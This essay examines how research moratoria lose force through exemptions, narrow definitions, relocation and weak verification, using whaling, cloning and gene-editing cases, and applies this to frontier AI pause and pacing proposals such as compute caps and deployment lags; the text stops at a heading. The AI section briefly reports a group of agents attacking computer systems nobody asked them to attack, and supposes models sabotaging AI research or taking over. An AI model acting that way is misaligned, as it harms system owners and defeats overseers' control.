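# How research moratoria erode through exemptions, and what this implies for pausing frontier AI

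## What a research moratorium is and how it can lose its effect

A research moratorium suspends a particular kind of scientific or technical work, under a law, a treaty, a funding rule or a voluntary agreement, until a set date or until some condition is met. Scientists and governments have adopted moratoria on gene splicing, human cloning and experiments with dangerous viruses. Several current proposals would suspend work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A moratorium can remain formally in force while much of the suspended work continues. This can happen because the moratorium defines the suspended work narrowly, because the work meets published conditions, or because of an exemption, a rule that permits otherwise forbidden work for some actors or purposes. The international moratorium on commercial whaling, for example, exempts whaling for research.

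Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". They place it between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, a permanent ban may follow, or the work may resume, with or without new limits. They reviewed twelve moratoria, on subjects from Antarctic mining to genetically modified crops, to judge what a moratorium on climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) could achieve.

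Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no built-in end. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposed restrictions on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, adds that the two differ in purpose, since people who want a ban think the activity is immoral or unacceptably dangerous, while a moratorium gives time to learn about the risks or strike a bargain. In practice, a moratorium works as a ban if the conditions for lifting it are too demanding or too vague for anyone to meet. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan called this "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His main example was the US Congress's refusal to fund most research on human embryos and fetuses, which was temporary only because the laws containing it had to be renewed regularly.

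Under a licensing system, by contrast, anyone who first obtains a licence may do the work. Britain governed embryo research this way in the 1990s, though its statute barred the authority from licensing changes to heritable DNA. Germany made such changes a crime. The responsible US committee said only that it would not "at present" consider proposals for them, wording that Cook-Deegan admired because the committee could reverse its position without a new law. An exemption that works by permit creates a small licensing system within a moratorium, and if permits are easy to get, the whole moratorium may become a licensing system in practice.

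A funding restriction withholds money but leaves the work legal. If a moratorium consists only of a funding restriction, it binds only people who take the money. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep became public in 1997, President Clinton could bar federal funds for cloning human beings, but he could only ask private laboratories to hold off.

### The parts of a moratorium

Herzog and Parson treat scope, actors and the conditions for ending as the three basic characteristics of a moratorium, and any further provisions as separate from the moratorium itself. This definition is reasonable, but many later problems arise in those further provisions, so the list should also include exemptions, the power to grant them and checks on compliance.

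A moratorium's scope determines which acts must stop. A 2019 proposal for a moratorium on heritable genome editing (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a resulting child can pass the change on) covered implanting edited embryos. According to the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, it did not cover laboratory work or the editing of non-reproductive cells. A moratorium also involves those who adopt it and those it binds. When these are the same people, as in a pact among researchers, they can usually enforce it only through persuasion, whereas a government or a funder can use law or money.

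Moratoria also differ in who grants exemptions, how compliance is checked and how they end. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, voted to prohibit marine climate engineering but exempted "legitimate scientific research" on fertilising the ocean. National governments issue the permits for that research, so the parties do not decide each case together. Compliance can be checked by inspection or self-reporting, or not checked at all. Herzog and Parson distinguish moratoria that end after a fixed term, after an outside event (they suggest a rise in global temperature past some threshold) or through a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Some drafters combine these, and some write non-binding conditions that express an expectation.

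### Why drafters grant exemptions

The most obvious reason for an exemption is that someone would otherwise refuse to sign. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states suspended for fifty years "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The United States also obtained a clause that lets any party withdraw if a proposed mining regime fails to take effect within three years, and start mining two years after that. This is a right to withdraw rather than an exemption, but it served the same purpose. Environmental groups had wanted a complete ban but still considered the result a victory. Herzog and Parson think a stricter text might not have survived the discovery of a valuable deposit.

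Support for a moratorium can also depend on whether it leaves out valuable research. In a letter titled *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade body, backed Clinton's request for a voluntary halt to human cloning. BIO also urged him to oppose hasty laws that might restrict research on copying cells and genes.

A 1998 Senate bill would have made it a crime to create human embryos, for any purpose, by the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. Drug companies, medical organisations and research groups campaigned against it, a filibuster blocked it, and no other cloning bill reached a vote that session. The legislators who would not exempt research ended up with no statute. Keeping valuable work going is also a reason for exemptions in its own right. In *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018)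 argue that policymakers tend to overreact to new breakthroughs by imposing a ban or a pause, and so give up the chance of dialogue or time-limited oversight. On this view, moratoria usually err by stopping too much.

A moratorium meant to last until people understand a risk has to allow research on that risk. If its scope forbids the research, the moratorium becomes permanent by accident. Allowing the research safely is harder in some fields than in others. In the 1970s, the main fear about gene splicing was that organisms would escape from the laboratory, and researchers could work on containment without running the dangerous experiments. In climate engineering, a small field trial differs from full deployment only in degree, so Parson and a colleague suggested two thresholds, with a moratorium above the higher one and permitted research below the lower one. AI proposals face a similar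 difficulty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, models a pause in which the United States and China both stop advancing AI capabilities but continue safety research, meaning work to make AI models behave as intended or to measure and limit the harm they can do.

### Five ways to lose effect without repeal

To distinguish the ways a moratorium can lose its effect, suppose the countries in a region suspend releases of genetically modified mosquitoes for ten years, exempt releases for research, and ask a panel of scientists to work out when a release would be safe.

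Someone may use an exemption for a particular purpose, such as research, to carry out the very activity the moratorium forbids. *One government issues a research permit for an entire province every year and collects a few jars of insects as its data.* Inspectors can check how many mosquitoes are released but not why, and a release that yields data may also do everything a commercial release would do. Herzog and Parson found that climate proposals that separate research from building an operational capability offer little guidance on how to tell the two apart. A long-running example is Japan's whaling under special permits, which a government gives its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research.

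A moratorium's definition of the research it restricts may be too narrow, or officials may later narrow it or read it narrowly. For example, if an agreement defines an altered mosquito as one with added DNA, a laboratory could delete a gene instead and release the insects. This happened with cloning, where several laws named particular techniques and scientists developed others that the laws didn't cover. Herzog and Parson conclude that every drafter faces a dilemma, because a broad rule blocks valuable research, while a specific one works for a while before "eroding over time to a symbolic commitment".

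A moratorium's definition can leave out relevant work even when everyone acts in good faith. Cook-Deegan describes a 1995 proposal to help women whose mitochondria, small cell structures with their own genes, carry a disease. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg with its nucleus removed, then fertilise it. The change was heritable because daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, but the method spliced no genes and fell outside the US committee's remit unless the researchers volunteered for review. Cook-Deegan thought the case for stopping it was weak. A gap in a definition matters only if the drafters had reason to stop the work it leaves out, and it is still contested whether this was true of the US pause on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. A newer response to such gaps is to define the activity by its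 result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that advances AI capabilities and let the parties extend the restriction to other approaches to AI.

Readers may also treat conditions for future permission as permission now. *The panel publishes its criteria for a safe release, and a company that judges its own strain to meet them releases it without asking anyone.* "Not unless these conditions hold" makes the conditions necessary, but the company treats them as sufficient and decides for itself whether they hold. The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?* recounts that the first international summit on human gene editing used this kind of wording in 2015, when it called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" certain conditions held. He Jiankui, the Chinese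 scientist who later edited the embryos of children born in 2018, pointed to published criteria of this kind.

A smaller case occurred in San Francisco in 1977. A federal committee had "approved" a new DNA carrier for gene splicing, but the director of the National Institutes of Health had not yet "certified" it, and the rules required both. News of the approval spread by telephone, and two researchers at the University of California used the carrier before it was certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know that "approved" and "certified" meant different things. He later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first.

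Work can move to actors, funders or countries that the moratorium does not bind. *A university that may no longer release the insects sells the strain to a firm in a neighbouring country that never signed.* In the United States, federal rules required an ethics board to review any research on in vitro fertilisation before the government could pay for it, and in 1980 the board ceased to exist. Private centres continued the research, using clinical fees and donations. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the federal government had lost its most direct means of influencing the field, and Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer even monitor the work.

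Researchers cannot always avoid restrictions by working abroad. In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put spliced DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. US rules still covered him because those on human subjects applied to researchers at his university wherever they worked, and those on gene splicing applied to any molecule that federal money had helped to make. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

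Finally, a moratorium can lose its effect because nobody checks compliance. *Every January each government reports that it released nothing, and no inspector has ever set a trap to check.* In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, the parent treaty of the London Protocol, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste at sea. The Soviet Union officially maintained that it had dumped none, but a 1993 report disclosed that it had done so routinely. For AI research, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways of checking, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and warns that some are not yet ready for use.

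### Circumvention, erosion and a test for both

These routes lead to two kinds of failure, circumvention and erosion. In circumvention, someone breaks or evades the rule, usually with some concealment. In erosion, people follow the rule but it no longer serves its purpose. The Soviet dumping was circumvention. The move of fertility research to private clinics was erosion, because lawmakers knew it would happen and no one disobeyed them. The two are hard to tell apart when a moratorium exempts work done for certain purposes, because whether a permit applicant is evading the rule or only using the exemption depends on whether they state their purpose honestly.

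Inspectors and penalties work against circumvention but achieve little against erosion, because inspectors would find no violation. Erosion can be remedied only by changing the moratorium's text or its interpretation. In October 1993, for example, Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan. When Greenpeace alleged a breach of international law, Russia's environment minister answered that the convention did not forbid such dumping, that the moratorium was voluntary, and that Russia had never joined it.

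Trade law has a remedy for this sort of harm. Under several World Trade Organization agreements, a state may bring a "non-violation complaint" when another state's conduct deprives it of a benefit it reasonably expected, even if the conduct breaks no rule. The system's founders wanted this remedy because a government could cut a tariff as promised and then cancel the effect with a subsidy. But when negotiators extended trade rules to patents and copyright in 1994, many states feared that such complaints would hold them to standards they had never accepted, and the members suspended their use in that field. A moratorium with a similar clause would invite the same objection from anyone relying on an exemption in good faith.

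Both kinds of failure can be assessed by asking how much of the targeted activity continued, under what authority, and who could have stopped it. The amount should be compared with the level before the moratorium. Herzog and Parson note that whaling continued at much lower levels after the moratorium than before it, and a rule that ends most of an activity has had an effect even if what remains is scandalous. Asking about authority distinguishes activity that a permit allowed from activity that a gap in the text allowed, and both from activity that broke the rule. Those able to stop the activity are often people the drafters did not plan for. Britain intended to keep dumping waste after 1983 but stopped because its seafarers' union refused to handle it. Russia dropped its dumping plans after 1993, when Japan promised money for a processing plant.

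## What proposals to pause or slow frontier AI forbid and allow

A pause on frontier AI would be a moratorium, while pacing would slow development without stopping it. The best-known early proposals were for a pause, but during 2026 many people inside and outside the AI companies turned to pacing instead. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives one reason for the change. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, whereas pacing would let a government speed up work when it felt secure and slow it down when institutions could not keep up. His complaint about pacing is that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

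A pacing rule is not a moratorium, but it has similar parts and can erode in the same ways.

### Calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The proposal allowed work to make existing models safer and more accurate. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories kept training, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

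In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The signers, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so. This prohibition is a moratorium, since it would end once both conditions were met. The signers did not specify which research counts as developing superintelligence, or who would judge whether scientists agree.

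Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, supplied many of the missing details in their draft treaty of November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set size, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how owners used them. Scher and his colleagues believe such a treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it at once, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

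### Calls to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for a pause or slowdown to begin, and someone could sign without having decided when to use the tools.

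Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, responded a week later with options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers. They regard the pause as a stopgap until companies can resume training under better rules.

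One such rule would reserve minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues' ideal option is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether a company is below it. A company with a good safety case could then move faster. But risk estimates are subjective, so they think this option is the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

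Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought much wider attention to pacing. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

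He proposed three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
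3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

As Amodei described pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

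In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

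Under the principle on testing, Amodei would let the government block a model's commercial release, and also its internal training or use, if this posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Although the policy is called "pacing", a company that received such an order would have to pause that model. He would require the government to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

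Some critics object to the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Amodei agrees with part of this criticism. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

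Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's standards, which Amodei hopes competitors will copy, "woefully inadequate".

### Capping the share of compute for capabilities

A compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, work that makes models better at performing tasks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how such a cap could work.

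The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip hours used, who started the job, and details such as the model or data involved. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. About every two weeks, it publishes the share of compute in each category, with an estimate of the error and a random sample of perhaps thirty non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. Once the figures are reliable, a government can limit the capabilities share, or companies can agree on a limit.

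In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company without pacing devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities, with 64 points going to research and 2 to customer traffic that it later uses in training. With pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for non-capabilities research and for classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. Of the 46 points that capabilities work loses, 32 go to customers, so most of the diverted compute would still earn money. Capping capabilities compute therefore costs a company much less than switching its chips off.

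A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities does not limit the absolute amount. A company that cut this share from 66% to 20% while tripling its total compute would comply with the rule and still have about nine-tenths of its original capabilities compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest preventing this kind of erosion by having the government measure how capable frontier models are becoming and adjust the required shares accordingly.

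Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

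An economic model casts some doubt on how much cutting capabilities research would add. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the compute from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's illustration instead moves compute towards customers. However, Gan's model only compares policies that limit how long any capability is delayed and how much service customers lose. A government willing to accept a longer delay could get more from cutting capabilities research.

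### Making companies wait to use new models

A deployment lag is a required wait before a newly trained model may be used for certain work, in particular AI research inside the company that made it. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months. Under that rule, a company that finished training a model in January could not use it to develop other models until October, and its researchers would work with older models in the meantime. A variant called a freeze bars any model above a set capability level from AI research, no matter how long ago the model was trained.

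A lag is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each new model speeds up research and so leads to a better model sooner. It does this by delaying each round, which also gives people longer to examine a model before it can influence its successors. Lifland and colleagues note that a lag postpones the point at which models can sabotage AI research or train the next model to serve their own goals. An internal lag would still let the company sell the new model to customers at once, while a uniform lag would make customers wait too.

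A lag does not limit compute, but it may still require the same disclosures as a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors effectively. To rule this out, an auditor needs an account of what all the chips are doing.

### Which of the two slows progress more

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in November 2026 for blocking internal deployment rather than moving compute. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They rate caps as about equal to lags and freezes or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. They think a cap slows progress immediately, while a lag or freeze has greater long-term and structural benefits. If politics were no obstacle,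 they would combine the approaches. In August, they and their colleagues had recommended choosing only one.

A cap would plausibly act sooner because it reduces the compute available for experiments on the day it takes effect. A lag only makes researchers use somewhat older models instead of the newest ones, a difference that may be small at first but grows as AI does more of the research.

The size of each effect depends on what drives progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

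software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If compute for experiments falls in the same proportion as the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's illustration, from 66 to 20, and labour stays the same, progress continues at (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its former rate. To slow progress as much, a lag would have to reduce combined human and AI labour by more than 60%, which it could do only if the newest models contributed far more than the previous ones. This calculation probably understates the effect of a cap, because a cap would also reduce the number of AI systems doing research that a company had the compute to run.

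The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, which would favour a lag. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers much more compute at the same time, and concludes that the evidence favours limits on compute. If Tadepalli is right, a government that chose a lag based on METR's figure might find that a company could make up much of the lost speed by buying more chips.

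| Proposal | Restricted | Still allowed | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Other AI research | Laboratories, or else governments | Not specified |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Other AI work | Not specified | Not specified |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing AI applications | Member states | Member states, partly by tracking chips |
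| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing yet | All current work | Left to later agreements | Left to later agreements |
| Amodei's principles | Models that pose unacceptable risks; rapid self-improvement | Training and progress at a moderated rate | Government | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| Compute cap | Capabilities research above a set share | Serving customers; safety research | Government, or companies by agreement | Outside auditors |
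| Deployment lag | Using the newest models for AI research | Training them; research with older models | Government, or each company for itself | Outside auditors |

### What governments and companies have adopted

By early December 2026 the United States had no federal law limiting the speed of AI development. Its main national measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments are voluntary and create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence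 Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn them into regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

The accord has no compute cap, no required wait and no government power to block a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits can show whether a company follows its own controls, but an auditor would find no breach of the accord however fast the company advanced. Amodei sees more value in the accord because it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such evaluators would help enforce a speed limit if a government later adopted one.

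Anthropic has gone further on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag about twenty times as long. The wait does not cover safety research, and because it is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models it covers and can shorten or drop it.

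Other companies have made fewer specific commitments to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI also briefly suspended some of its training in August and September. The closest governments have come to coordinating is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House agreed to set up with China.

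Congress may be more active from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any regulation the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate on safety.

### The risk of losing the lead

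The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would keep going. If US companies held back and Chinese companies continued, China might build the most powerful AI first, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the United States would have given up its lead for little gain in safety.

In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China by other means. He would block its purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop it from using foreign data centres remotely, prevent the theft of models, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic pacing would itself slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. These replies partly conflict. If security measures stopped copying altogether, Chinese progress would no longer depend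 on how fast American companies moved, so a slower American pace would narrow the gap.

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers this advantage more important than a research lead of a few months. More compute allows more AI researchers, more simultaneous experiments and more AI workers across the economy. If American companies cut the share of their compute spent on capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and Chinese companies kept theirs at 66%, the United States would still have about 2.7 times as much compute for that research.

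American compute belongs to competing companies, however, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its own. If four American companies each held a quarter of the US total and kept to the 20% cap, each would have about two-thirds as much compute for capabilities research as a single Chinese project. Parrack also considers the possibility that export controls fail, which would reduce the nine-to-one advantage.

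An agreement that bound China would answer the objection more directly. Lifland and colleagues want pacing to become international as early as possible, but they would start with domestic pacing because the US government could require it with little preparation. The United States and China would accept the restrictions together under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so neither would have to slow down alone. Each would, however, have to let the other check how it uses its chips.

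## Scientific permits under the whaling moratorium

From 1987 to 2019 Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research, although a moratorium had set commercial catch limits at zero. Opponents called it commercial whaling in disguise. The hunt is unusually well documented because Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, whose judges examined one of the research programmes in detail.

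The moratorium is part of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), made up of the member governments, sets catch limits, seasons and sanctuaries in an annex called the Schedule. Amending the Schedule requires three-quarters of the votes cast, and an amendment does not bind a member that objects in time. The research exemption, Article VIII, is in the convention itself, so the IWC cannot change it by amending the Schedule.

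### Article VIII, clause by clause

*Science Friction* (Caddell, 2014) traces the exemption to the United States, which included one in its law implementing the 1931 whaling treaty. A 1937 international agreement had a similar clause, and the drafters of the 1946 convention kept it. The most authoritative reading of the convention's text is the International Court of Justice's judgment in Australia's case, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

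Article VIII lets any member government grant its nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whalers therefore apply to their own government, and no other country has to agree. That government also sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit". Whaling in accordance with the article is "exempt from the operation of this Convention", and therefore from the zero catch limits, the whale sanctuary around Antarctica and a separate moratorium on factory ships, which process whales at sea.

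The government must report each permit to the IWC "at once", and it may revoke a permit at any time. In 1979 the IWC amended the Schedule to require governments to submit proposed permits to its Scientific Committee before issuing them. Most of the committee's members are scientists nominated by governments. The committee can criticise a proposal but cannot block it, and when its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view.

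The second paragraph of Article VIII requires whalers to process the whales "so far as practicable" and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. The rule prevents waste, but it also means lethal research produces meat to sell, and a larger sample produces more. Australia accepted that the paragraph allows such sales.

The remaining paragraphs require governments to pass on research results at least once a year and to collect biological data from factory ships and land stations. The drafters evidently expected ordinary whaling to supply much of the data and special permits to supplement it. They did not define scientific research or set a maximum number of whales.

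These gaps mattered little while commercial whaling was legal, since few whalers needed an exemption. As early as 1957, Norway accused the Soviet Union of using research permits to enlarge its catch, but most permits were small. Japan's permits for 1961 to 1963, for example, covered three right whales a year.

### From zero catch limits to research whaling

In 1982 the IWC voted to set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season at sea and the 1986 coastal season. It promised to keep the limits under review, based on the best scientific advice, and to assess their effects by 1990.

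Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected, so the zero catch limits did not bind them. The United States then threatened to exclude Japan from valuable fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection in 1986, effective after the 1986–87 season. The next season, its fleet returned to the Antarctic with special permits for the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic (JARPA).

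Australia later argued that Japan had planned this from the start. In 1983 a Japanese official had described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. The moratorium had been justified on the grounds that nobody had enough data to manage whaling properly, so Japan said it wanted to begin collecting data as soon as possible. Both accounts could be true, because if a moratorium is to end after a scientific review, the country most eager to end it has the best reason to do the research.

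The two countries also disagreed about whether the data were needed. In 1994 the IWC agreed on a new procedure for calculating catch limits. Australia argued that this procedure did not use the kind of information JARPA obtained by killing whales, while Japan said it required "a huge amount of scientific data" at each step.

JARPA's first plan was to kill 825 Antarctic minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan dropped the sperm whales and began with a target of 300 minkes, later raising it to 400, plus or minus 10%. In 2005 it replaced JARPA with JARPA II, which roughly doubled the minke target and added fin and humpback whales. Japan proposed the new plan before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, so 63 of the committee's participants declined to assess it. Japan also ran two similar programmes in the North Pacific, JARPN and JARPN II, alongside the Antarctic ones. Successor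 programmes named NEWREP later followed in both regions.

| Programme | Period | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA (Antarctic) | 1987–2005 | 300 minke, later 400 | More than 6,700 |
| JARPN (North Pacific) | 1994–1999 | 100 minke | About 500 |
| JARPN II (North Pacific) | 2000–2016 | Minke, sei, Bryde's and sperm whales; numbers varied | At least 211 in 2012 |
| JARPA II (Antarctic) | 2005–2014 | 850 minke, 50 fin, 50 humpback | About 3,600 minke by 2013; 18 fin in the first seven seasons |
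| NEWREP-A (Antarctic) | 2015–2019 | 333 minke | About 1,330 |
| NEWREP-NP (North Pacific) | 2017–2019 | About 300 minke and sei | About 300 a year |

Special permits covered far more whales after the moratorium than before it. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan killed 840 whales under special permit in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. In the first two decades or so after it, Japan killed roughly 8,700 minkes in the Antarctic alone, or more than 400 a year. For all countries combined, Caddell cites a rate of scientific catches from 1986 to 2002 that was almost three times the rate from 1949 to 1987.

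### The Court's two questions

Australia sued Japan in May 2010 over JARPA II alone, and New Zealand intervened. In its judgment of 31 March 2014, the Court favoured neither a narrow nor a broad reading of Article VIII. It held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions as it likes, but that the government's own opinion is not enough to establish that the whales are being killed for science.

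The Court divided the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two questions, and a permit had to pass on both. One was whether the programme involved scientific research. Australia, relying on its expert witness Mangel, proposed four criteria: achievable objectives that matter for conserving and managing whales, appropriate methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court replied that these criteria reflected one expert's view of good research rather than the meaning of the treaty, and it declined to offer its own definition. JARPA II passed easily because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data on subjects that the IWC's own guidelines recognised.

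The other question was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. The Court asked whether the way Japan had designed and run the programme was "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". This test is objective, so officials' private motives do not settle the matter. A government may also hope to preserve jobs or resume commercial whaling, but the research alone must justify the number of whales killed. It may sell the meat to pay for the research, but it may not kill extra whales to raise money. The Court expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the basis for its decision.

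With this approach, the judges did not have to rule on what counts as science, a question that had divided the Scientific Committee for years. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* quotes Nick Gales, its chief scientist and a witness for Australia, as saying that Japan "couldn't defend why they were taking up to 850 minke whales". This kind of test could apply to other exemptions that depend on purpose, including one for AI safety research.

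### Why 850 whales?

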